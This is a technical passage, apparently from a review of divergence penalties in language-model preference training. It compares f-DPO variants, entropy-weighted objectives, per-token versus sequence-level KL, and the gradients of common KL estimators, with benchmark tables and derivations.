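The method does not work with total variation or chi-squared. Their derivatives at zero are finite, so the optimal policy may give some responses zero probability and μ(y) stays in the equation. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that, for smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, the method works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, even if f is not convex.

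The same loss also provably results from a penalty that covers only the responses in the preference dataset and leaves all others unregularised. With this restricted penalty and reverse KL, if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 1/e (37%) of its reference probability. Training on a finite dataset therefore doesn't guarantee the behaviour of the full objective. In particular, forward KL in theory gives every answer a minimum probability, but this minimum need not hold for answers that never appear in a preference pair.

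### Accuracy and diversity on Anthropic HH

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH. This dataset records which of two assistant replies people judged more helpful or less harmful. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses to each test prompt.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
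| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, so guessing would score 50%. Every measure of diversity is better with forward KL than with reverse KL, but accuracy is 13 percentage points lower. The diversity trend has small reversals among the α-divergences.

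The accuracies are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. All six are whole multiples of 1/256, so the test set probably had 256 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to be noise, but α = 0.5 may not be better than α = 0.3, and forward KL's 54.30% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The ranking was slightly different for response quality. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge, Jensen-Shannon, despite its marginally lower accuracy, beat reverse KL. It also beat the α-divergence, which was slightly better than forward KL. Later sections cover the same paper's comparison of f-DPO with PPO and its bound on the effect of divergence on calibration.

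### More diversity or less training?

A model that has changed little from its reference keeps most of the reference's variety. A model trained with forward KL could therefore score well on diversity simply because it has changed less.

The forward loss does stop early. Take β = 0.1 and a pair in which the chosen response still has its reference probability, while the rejected one has fallen to a hundredth of its own. The margin, meaning the quantity inside σ, is

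forward KL: 0.1/0.01 − 0.1/1 = 9.9,

reverse KL: 0.1 · log(1/0.01) = 0.46.

The loss starts at 0.69 for any divergence. In this example it is still 0.49 under reverse KL, but only 0.00005 under forward KL. Reverse KL would need a ratio of e^99 between u_w and u_l to reach the same margin as forward KL. Compared with the reverse loss, the forward loss pushes the rejected response's log-probability down about 77 times more weakly and the chosen response's up about 7,700 times more weakly. In a 200-token response, a hundredfold fall in the rejected response's probability takes only a 2.3% drop in the probability of each token.

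The other divergences fall in between, apart from Jensen-Shannon:

| Divergence | Margin in the example | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Reverse KL | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| α = 0.7 | 3.45 | 0.03 |
| Forward KL | 9.90 | 0.00005 |

This is almost the order of the entropies in the HH experiment, with only reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon swapped. But someone who believed that forward KL preserves coverage would predict much the same order, so the match does not settle the question.

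The accuracies are more informative because all six policies would have the same accuracy at their optima. For all of these divergences, f′ increases with u, so the ideal policy raises the probability of responses with higher rewards by a larger factor, and all six policies would rank every pair identically. The fall from 67% to 54% must therefore come from training, either because it stopped early or because the policy generalised less well to new pairs.

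Under forward KL, raising the chosen response's probability can also add at most 0.1 to the margin, because it only reduces β/u_w from 0.1 towards zero. Nearly all of the increase in the margin therefore has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. The standard DPO loss is the same whether the chosen response's probability doubles and the rejected one's halves, or they fall to a half and an eighth of their starting values. Under forward KL, the margin is 0.15 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the loss is lower when both responses become less likely.

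The HH table lacks a row for the SFT model, which would show how far each policy had moved. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, supply one. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on HH, starting every run from the same SFT model with the same β, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 judged the responses against the dataset's preferred responses and against those of the SFT model. (Their entropies are on a different scale from Wang and colleagues'.)

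| Model | Win rate against preferred (%) | Win rate against SFT (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.5 | – | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.125 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.723 | 0.139 | 0.299 |

The model trained with forward KL ended up close to where it started. Its win rate against the preferred responses rose by one point, compared with 15 for DPO, and its entropy fell by about a fifth as much as under DPO. One would expect roughly the same from a DPO run stopped early. However, distinct-1 fell as far as it did under DPO, so forward KL did change the model's wording.

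The α = 0.1 run looks more promising. It lost slightly more than half as much entropy as DPO, and its win rate against the preferred responses was within a point of DPO's, although it was 7.5 points behind in the comparison with SFT. A divergence close to reverse KL may therefore offer a better trade-off between entropy and win rate than forward KL, but an early DPO checkpoint might have offered the same trade-off.

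Kim and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of saturation. They kept the forward-KL ratios but replaced the logistic loss with one that can give more weight to pairs the policy already separates clearly. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.5% and entropy fell from 3.354 to 3.237. Both changes brought the forward-KL policy closer to DPO, as the "trains less" explanation predicts, but still left it far short.

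A decisive experiment would match the models on one quantity before comparing them on another:

- **Matched reward.** Train reverse-KL policies at several values of β, saving checkpoints along the way, and pick one whose win rate equals the forward-KL policy's. If the two have the same entropy and self-BLEU, forward KL has only trained less. If the forward-KL policy is more varied at the same win rate, its diversity is a real gain.
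- **Matched divergence.** Pick checkpoints that are equally far from the reference, then compare both win rate and diversity. The distance has to be the same quantity for both, such as reverse KL estimated on each policy's own samples. Measuring each policy by its own penalty would compare different units.

The forward-KL runs need a range of β as well. Using β = 0.1 for both losses doesn't make the comparison fair, because their gradients are equal at the start of training but soon differ. In the example above, forward KL would need a β of about 0.005 to have the same margin as reverse KL.

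Sampling temperature is another easy way to control diversity. Raising it flattens the token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues raised the reverse-KL model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, distinct-2 rose from 0.151 to 0.657, whereas switching to forward KL raised it only to 0.210. A developer who wants a little more variety could raise the temperature slightly, so forward KL is useful only if its responses are better at equal diversity.

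*f-PO* (2024) has a confusingly similar name but changes a different divergence. It keeps DPO's optimal policy as the target and varies how training measures the policy's distance from that target. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, four versions of f-PO had entropies between 2.30 and 2.53, all lower than DPO's, and slightly higher win rates than DPO against the preferred responses. Those results don't show the effect of changing the penalty towards the reference.

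### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Another way to control diversity is to keep reverse KL but weight its two parts separately. These are the policy's entropy, H(π), and the part that favours text the reference considers likely, known as the cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref). The usual objective gives both the weight β. Giving the entropy a weight of ρβ instead turns the objective into

E[ r(y) ] + ρβ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

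which is ordinary RLHF when ρ = 1. The best policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1/ρ) · exp( r(y)/(ρβ) ) / Z,

and the corresponding loss on preference pairs is

L = −log σ( ρβ · log[ π(y_w)/π(y_l) ] − β · log[ π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ] ).

This method differs from DPO in only one coefficient. Its optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy with each response's probability raised to the power 1/ρ and then normalised, so ρ acts as a temperature on whole responses. Unlike ordinary temperature, which is applied one token at a time, ρ leaves the ranking of complete responses unchanged.

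In the earlier three-answer example, A was six times as likely as B regardless of β or the direction of KL, but changing ρ changes that ratio. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 2, A gets 71% of the probability, B 29% and the bad answer C 0.3%. B's share is twice what it was under forward KL, and C's is about an eighth of what it was. With ρ = 0.9, the ratio of A to B rises from 6 to 7.3.

This flexibility ties the policy less closely to the reference. The best policy would be a flatter or sharper version of the reference even if every response had the same reward. At ρ = 2, a gibberish string with a reference probability of 10^(−12) enters the formula as 10^(−6), and there are a great many such strings.

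Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, call this method H-DPO and mostly set ρ below 1, which lowers entropy. They argue that reverse KL is not mode-seeking enough, because a single bell curve fitted to two nearby peaks can still spread over both. This argument treats the penalty as a fit to the reference, the confusion described earlier, but their experiments can be judged separately from it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-generated preferences, with β = 0.01 and three random seeds.

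| ρ | GSM8K, school maths (%) | HumanEval, coding (%) | MMLU-Pro, knowledge (%) | IFEval, instructions (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.40 | 28.77 | 31.83 | 59.63 | 1.323 |
| 0.95 | 27.77 | 30.70 | 32.37 | 60.17 | 1.223 |
| 0.9 | 28.83 | 29.63 | 32.30 | 60.93 | 1.113 |
| 0.8 | 28.66 | 27.77 | 31.93 | 59.90 | 0.977 |

The gains are small. The GSM8K gain is about the size of the reported error, while the HumanEval and IFEval gains are clearer. Sharper sampling alone does not explain them, because the scores were measured at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where even a DPO model nearly always outputs its most likely token. Lowering β did not have the same effect either. DPO with β = 0.009 gives entropy the same weight as ρ = 0.9 with β = 0.01, but it scored only 25.13% on GSM8K and 26.37% on HumanEval.

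Models trained for lower entropy could still produce varied output. When Omura and colleagues tested several sampling temperatures on MMLU-Pro, models with smaller ρ had higher entropy than DPO at the same accuracy, because these sharper models could be sampled at a higher temperature before they started making mistakes. Results on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B were mixed, with slight gains on IFEval and a fall on HumanEval from 2.73% to 0.57% at ρ = 0.9.

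In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the same objective with ρ above 1, which raises entropy, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. They are concerned that DPO exaggerates majority opinion, as in the earlier example of a response that 73% of annotators prefer. Raising the entropy weight ρβ to 1 would make the model's odds match the annotators' in that example, but they got the best results with a weight well below 1. Some of the disagreement in preference data is noise, and exaggerating the majority view a little filters it out.

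The Soft Preference Learning experiments compared methods at equal quality, unlike the forward-KL experiments. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on HH with β = 0.1 and ρ from 1 to 11, and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO sampled at a range of temperatures on all nine plots. It also did better on six of the nine when DPO used samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, such as min-p. At high temperatures, DPO's responses filled up with non-words, whereas Soft Preference Learning lost quality more gradually.

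Raising ρ also increases the margin produced by any given change in the policy, as a larger β would in DPO, so here too the benefit may come from training the policy less. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout. They did not include a DPO run with β = 0.2, which would show how much of the benefit at ρ = 2 comes from weighting the entropy separately.

The mathematics experiments used a training recipe close to that of Omura and colleagues, but with β = 0.1. With ρ = 1.1, at least one of 128 attempts was correct for 58.3% of hard GSM8K problems, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a temperature of 1.1. On easy problems, a single attempt succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 34.2% for DPO. Much of the advantage on hard problems depended on the sampler. With min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems, while Soft Preference Learning did best on hard problems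 from MATH, a more difficult benchmark.

The two papers move entropy in opposite directions and both report improvements, but mostly for different uses. Less entropy helps when a user takes one answer, and more entropy helps when something can check many answers and keep the best, so a single setting of ρ is unlikely to suit both. Omura and colleagues also saw this on HumanEval, where ρ = 1.1 became the better setting beyond 100 samples. The papers disagree on GSM8K, where Omura and colleagues found that ρ below 1 helped even with many samples. They averaged over problems of all difficulties, tuned the temperature and used a β ten times smaller, so their DPO baseline already had a different entropy weight.

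### Tests on larger models

Forward-KL f-DPO has had little testing beyond 2.8 billion parameters, perhaps because reverse KL came out best in the original f-DPO results. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) left other divergences out of its comparisons for that reason. Slocum and colleagues did include f-DPO as a baseline on their 7-billion-parameter model, with seven settings from reverse to forward KL. They report that Soft Preference Learning was always competitive with the alternatives or better. When they raised α above 1, past forward KL, the model produced incoherent text.

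Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with SquaredPO, a loss that uses the non-convex function f(u) = (log u)²/2. They designed it to stop the chosen response's probability from collapsing. They report that it does so, performs competitively with DPO, and resists over-optimisation better during four passes through the data. But SquaredPO saturates sooner than forward KL. In the example with β = 0.1 and a rejected response at a hundredth of its reference probability, its margin is 46. Some of its resistance to over-optimisation may therefore come from stopping early.

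Kim and colleagues instead propose a loss that keeps DPO's optimal policy but changes how much each pair counts during training. Compared with DPO, it raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the preferred responses from 48.5% to 57.0% and its entropy from 2.801 to 3.010. It also raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 15.1% to 19.1%, but the larger tests did not measure diversity. The Pythia result suggests that some of the variety DPO loses is lost because of how it trains, and that a developer can recover it without changing the divergence.

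Theoretical work on other divergences is ahead of experiments. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* proves that two strategies for choosing which feedback to collect lead to efficient learning under a broad class of divergences, but it does not address which divergence gives better responses from a large model.

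## Is a per-token constraint the same as a sequence-level one?

The expected sum of the per-token KLs equals the sequence-level KL if the text before each token is sampled from the distribution over which the sequence-level KL takes its expectation. Their gradients can still differ, because an early token affects how far the policy diverges later, and a loss that treats each token separately ignores this effect.

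### The chain rule

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t|y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|y_<t) ).

Here y_t is the token at position t, and its prefix y_<t is all the response tokens before it. Reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the policy samples.

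To average the right-hand side, take a single position t. Its term does not contain the tokens after t, so they drop out of the average. For a given prefix, the policy draws y_t from π_θ(·|y_<t), and the average log-ratio over that draw is, by definition, the KL between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t) ) ].

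Responses can have different lengths, because the marker that ends a response counts as a token.

Swapping the two models in the proof gives the rule for forward KL:

KL(π_ref‖π_θ) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|y_<t) ‖ π_θ(·|y_<t) ) ].

The prefixes now have to come from the reference model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derive both rules for distillation, where a teacher model replaces the reference.

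Sampling prefixes from the policy rather than the reference can greatly change how much a difference between the models counts. Suppose the reference starts half of its responses with a certain phrase, and the policy now does so only 1% of the time. If the KL divergence between their continuations after that phrase is 2 nats in both directions, those continuations add 0.02 nats to reverse KL, which uses the policy's prefixes, and 1 nat to forward KL, which uses the reference's.

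### Sequential KL

Preference datasets contain fixed responses, which may come from people, other models or an older version of the policy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, define sequential KL as the sum of next-token KLs along one such response:

SeqKL(y; π₁‖π₂) = Σ_t KL( π₁(·|y_<t) ‖ π₂(·|y_<t) ).

The sequential KL takes its prefixes from the dataset, so it is neither the reverse nor the forward KL between the models. If the policy has drifted only in responses that start with b, and every response in the dataset starts with a, the sequential KL is zero. If the policy stops writing b altogether, the drift after b no longer affects the reverse KL, but it still counts in full towards the sequential KL along any dataset response that starts with b.

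If the reference model generated the dataset, averaging SeqKL(y; π_ref‖π_θ) over all the responses gives an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level forward KL. Averaging over only the chosen or only the rejected responses does not, because annotators selected them.

### Why the gradients differ

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is a or b, and the policy and reference model both give each a probability of 0.5. After a, their next-token distributions are identical. After b, the reverse KL between those distributions is 2 nats. The policy generates b half the time, so the total reverse KL is 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat, whether computed over whole responses or summed token by token.

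Now let p be the policy's probability of b and keep its behaviour after b fixed. Then

KL = p · log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/0.5) + 2p.

The policy sets p through a logit, the raw score it gives to b before converting scores into probabilities. At p = 0.5, a small increase in this logit raises p by a quarter as much. The logarithmic terms are at their minimum there, so their slope is zero, while 2p has a slope of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 with respect to the logit. Minimising the sequence-level KL therefore makes b less likely. If nothing else changed, p would settle at 0.12, where the KL is 0.57 nats.

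With a per-token loss, the training program samples responses, treats them as fixed text, and differentiates the KL at each position separately. The models assign the same probabilities at the first position, so the gradient on the logit of b is zero. The 2 nats of KL after b affect only the probabilities of the token that follows b.

Using a per-token loss instead of a sequence-level objective can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose responses that start with the token b earn 0.1 more reward on average but, with β = 0.1, incur a penalty of 0.2 for divergence in later tokens. The sequence-level objective makes b less likely because the penalty exceeds the extra reward. With a per-token loss, the later penalty doesn't affect the first token, so the extra reward makes b more likely.

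*EMA Policy Gradient* shows that, in general, the sequence-level gradient weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, while the per-token gradient uses only the token's own. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) therefore calls the per-token version a partial gradient. Zucchet and Linderman add that following it does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. One reason they give for using it anyway is that the missing term is noisy and takes a lot of computation to estimate.

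For forward KL, the per-token gradients add up to the full sequence-level gradient if the prefixes are sampled from the reference model, because changing the policy does not change those prefixes. Using forward KL at each token with prefixes sampled from the policy is less sound. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that the result is not even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

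A penalty can be computed per token and still act on the whole sequence. InstructGPT's per-token penalty was part of the reward, and reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the token-level and response-level views are equivalent if training doesn't discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a penalty 200 tokens later would count for only 13% of its value.

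### Charging tokens for later divergence

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing term in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces every token in that response. Implementations usually add a separate KL penalty to the loss for each token.

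The new method, FRPO, drops that penalty and lowers each token's advantage A instead:

A_t = A − β · Σ_{j≥t} log( π_θ(y_j|y_<j) / π_ref(y_j|y_<j) ).

In the two-token example, this lowers the advantage of b by 2β on average, which restores the missing gradient. The change needs about ten lines of code and no extra passes through the model.

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The table shows their average results over six mathematics benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted equally.

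| Model | Measure | No KL (%) | Per-token KL in the loss (%) | FRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@16 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 1.7B | single attempt | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| 4B | pass@16 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 4B | single attempt | 42.5 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| 30B | pass@16 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| 30B | single attempt | 49.9 | 45.7 | 53.6 |

FRPO was clearly best on the largest model, where the ordinary penalty did worse than no penalty. On the 4B model the ordinary penalty did better than FRPO, particularly on AIME 2025, where its pass@16 was 50.9% against FRPO's 42.2%. The results show no steady trend with model size, and differences between training runs could explain some of them.

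FRPO also changes the strength of the penalty. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token over a 2,000-token solution and β = 0.01, FRPO lowers the first token's advantage by 0.2, while a penalty on that token alone would lower it by about 0.0001. On the 30B model, FRPO kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference. A stronger ordinary penalty might also have done this. Comparing FRPO with ordinary penalties at several larger values of β would show how much of the gain comes from penalising tokens for later divergence.

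### Summing, averaging and length

The sequence-level KL is the sum of the per-token KLs, by the chain rule, but many training programs divide this sum by the response length, which weakens the penalty for the same β. For 200-token responses, β = 0.1 on the sum is as strong as β = 20 on the average.

A summed penalty in the reward penalises long responses more than short ones. If the policy has drifted by 0.02 nats per token and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 points of reward for a 200-token response and 2 points for a 1,000-token response. Shorter responses therefore reduce the penalty, even if the policy stays just as far from the reference at each token.

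Averaging the log-ratio over tokens removes this pressure on length, but it gives the policy an incentive to dilute an unusual passage by surrounding it with text that the reference model would also have written. A single token with a log-ratio of 4 adds 0.2 to the average in a 20-token response but only 0.01 in a 400-token one. A per-token loss on fixed samples creates neither incentive, because it does not account for how each token affects what follows, including when the response ends.

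GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the response's length. This leaves the balance between them at each token unchanged, but a token in a 1,000-token response has a fifth as much influence as one in a 200-token response.

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so making every token of the chosen response slightly more likely lowers the loss more when that response is long. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, averages log-probabilities instead, which *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes as a way to control response length.

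### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

A uniform penalty penalises a nat of divergence equally at every token, although some tokens matter much more than others. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, using a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward to teach it eight-digit addition.

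Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers. Its mistakes mostly came from a few "critical tokens", where it could either copy the extra digit or continue as if the number were shorter. If it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong. The pre-trained model was also less confident on these tokens than on the rest of its output.

Vassoyan and colleagues divide the entropy of the pre-trained model's next-token distribution by its maximum possible value, then subtract the result from 1 to measure certainty. Their method multiplies the KL penalty at each token by this certainty raised to a power, 150 in the main experiment. The critical tokens' certainty was about 0.13 below the average for other tokens. If that average is close to 1, the penalty on a critical token shrinks by a factor of about a billion, while a token with a certainty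 of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty.

The model learned eight-digit addition faster with this change. Under the standard penalty, its probability of getting critical tokens right often fell back to where it had started. In a wider test with nine random seeds, powers from 10 to 500 gave only a slight advantage, with large error margins, and performance dropped sharply at 10,000. A power that high removes most of the penalty even at a certainty of 0.999, so the penalty on ordinary tokens was probably useful.

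The method depends on the pre-trained model having low confidence in the tokens it gets wrong. If its confidence in them is high, the full penalty remains on the tokens that most need to change.

### Learning the weights from preference pairs

Christopoulou and colleagues apply position-dependent weights to preference data. In SparsePO, a small network uses the reference model's internal activations to give each token a weight, often exactly zero. The weights multiply both the token log-ratios in a DPO-style loss and a sequential KL term. The log-ratios and the KL term can share one set of weights or use separate sets. A simpler version, MaPO, calculates shared weights directly from the activations.

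SparsePO first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier choosing the preferred responses. Its policies covered a much wider range of KL than those of other methods but did not get clearly higher rewards. MaPO beat DPO at moderate KL.

On a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, Pythia-1.4B trained on Anthropic HH averaged 6.65 with SparsePO's shared weights and 5.74 with DPO, while the SFT model averaged 7.22. Nearly all of the gain over DPO came from two benchmarks, and many of the other scores were close to zero. The model therefore lost less general ability with SparsePO than with DPO, but these benchmarks do not measure helpfulness or harmlessness.

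In the summarisation experiment, SparsePO's summaries of Reddit posts were closer to the reference summaries than DPO's were at a similar self-BLEU. SparsePO's summaries did worse on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the source, and the differences disappeared at a sampling temperature of 1.0.

For code, each preference pair had one program that passed its tests and one that failed. StarCoder-1B was then given 100 attempts at each test problem. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it solved 64.8% of problems after SparsePO training with shared weights and 62.4% after DPO, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. On HumanEval, it solved 42.7% after SparsePO and 46.3% after DPO, a difference of 6 problems out of 164. Neither method has a clear advantage, since SparsePO did better on MBPP and DPO did better on HumanEval.

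### Updating the weights during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that fixed weights go out of date. In their experiments, only 34% of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. Se-DPO therefore recalculates the weights at every step after a short warm-up. A small network computes each token's weight from two inputs: the size of the token's current log-ratio, multiplied by β, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. The weights average 1 within each response and multiply the token log-ratios in the DPO loss.

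Zhao and colleagues tested Se-DPO on preference pairs made from the models' own responses and labelled by a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, measure win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Model and annotator | Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
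| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | DPO | 29.6 | 23.2 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 34.2 | 28.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 26.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 44.4 | 29.6 | 7.9 |

The win rates are consistently higher than DPO's, but the 8B models did worse on MT-Bench. The PairRM version scored about 9.5 for writing and only 3.9 for mathematics. With ArmoRM, the 8B model's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's. Extra length does not explain the whole gain, since the length-corrected win rate rose from 38.2% to 47.4%.

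Updating the weights after the warm-up seems to matter, since freezing them at that point raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by less than a point over DPO with either annotator. The method is also sensitive to the length of the warm-up. On Arena-Hard, the 3B model scored 28.8% when the warm-up took 4% of training, but 22.8% when it took 20% and 22.1% without one, both slightly below DPO's score.

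Zhao and colleagues present a high weight as a weaker KL penalty, but their derivation points the other way. If the penalty at position t has strength β_t, the best policy satisfies

r_t = β_t · log( π(y_t|y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|y_<t) ) + a term that depends only on the prefix.

Halving a token's penalty should therefore halve the weight on its log-ratio, as it does in SparsePO, but in Se-DPO it doubles the weight. The terms that depend on the prefix also do not cancel, because the chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes once they diverge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and call their loss an approximation.

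Training pushes harder on tokens with larger weights, so their probabilities may well move further from the reference model's. The experiments support giving tokens unequal weights in DPO, but they do not test whether the benefit comes from a weaker KL penalty on important tokens.

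## Does it matter whether the penalty sits in the reward or in the loss?

Placement can change which divergence the penalty limits, and some placements remove the penalty's effect or reverse it. A penalty in the reward is a fixed number attached to a sampled response, and reinforcement learning makes heavily penalised responses less likely. When the penalty is in the loss, the training program differentiates its formula. Programs can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the KL from samples, and with most estimators either placement gives only part of the correct gradient.

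### Three estimators of reverse KL

Write ℓ for the log-ratio log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) of a sampled output y, which can be a token or a whole response. The usual estimators go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, and most papers call them k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, where e^(−ℓ) is the ratio π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)

Of k1, k2 and k3, only k1 can be negative. For an output that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference, k1 is 0.69, k2 is 0.24 and k3 is 0.19. For an output that is half as likely, they are −0.69, 0.24 and 0.31.

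The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL by definition. k3 has the same average because e^(−ℓ) averages exactly 1, so the extra terms cancel. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL. In the earlier two-answer example, where the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, k1 and k3 average 0.37 nats and k2 averages 0.28.

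The k3 estimator is attractive because it is less noisy than k1. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos simulated a choice among 100 outputs and found that k3 generally measured the KL more accurately than k1. With few samples, k2 was also more accurate than k1, but its bias became the larger problem as the number of samples grew. But training needs the gradient of the KL, and an accurate estimate of the KL's value can have the wrong gradient.

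### The two parts of the gradient

When the policy changes, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons. The formula gives a different number for each output, and the policy samples different outputs. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π_θ(y) ].

The gradient of the expected KL penalty has two parts. The first comes from changes in the per-sample penalty k, and the second from changes in the probability of each sample. Putting k in the loss and differentiating it on fixed samples gives only the first part, while putting k in the reward gives only the second. Either placement alone gives the correct gradient only if the part it leaves out is zero.

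Probabilities always sum to 1, so

E[ ∇log π_θ(y) ] = Σ π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y) = 0.

The k1 estimator is log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y), with y sampled from π_θ. The reference is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π_θ(y), which averages zero over those samples. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of reverse KL is exactly the average of k1 · ∇log π_θ(y), which is the term that policy gradient training produces when k1 is in the reward.

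The gradient of **k2** is ℓ · ∇log π_θ(y), the same expression that k1 produces in the reward. k2 therefore has the right gradient when used in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

**k3.** Differentiating gives ∇k3 = (1 − e^(−ℓ)) · ∇log π_θ(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−Σ π_θ(y) · [ π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) ] · ∇log π_θ(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

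In the loss, then, k3 estimates the value of reverse KL but has the gradient of forward KL. In the reward it supplies what is left of the reverse KL gradient after subtracting that part:

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

Tang and Munos (2025) derived the results for a penalty in the loss. They call KL(π_ref‖π_θ) "reverse", the opposite of the naming used here. *EMA Policy Gradient* repeats the derivation and gets the same results for all three estimators. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients of k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss.

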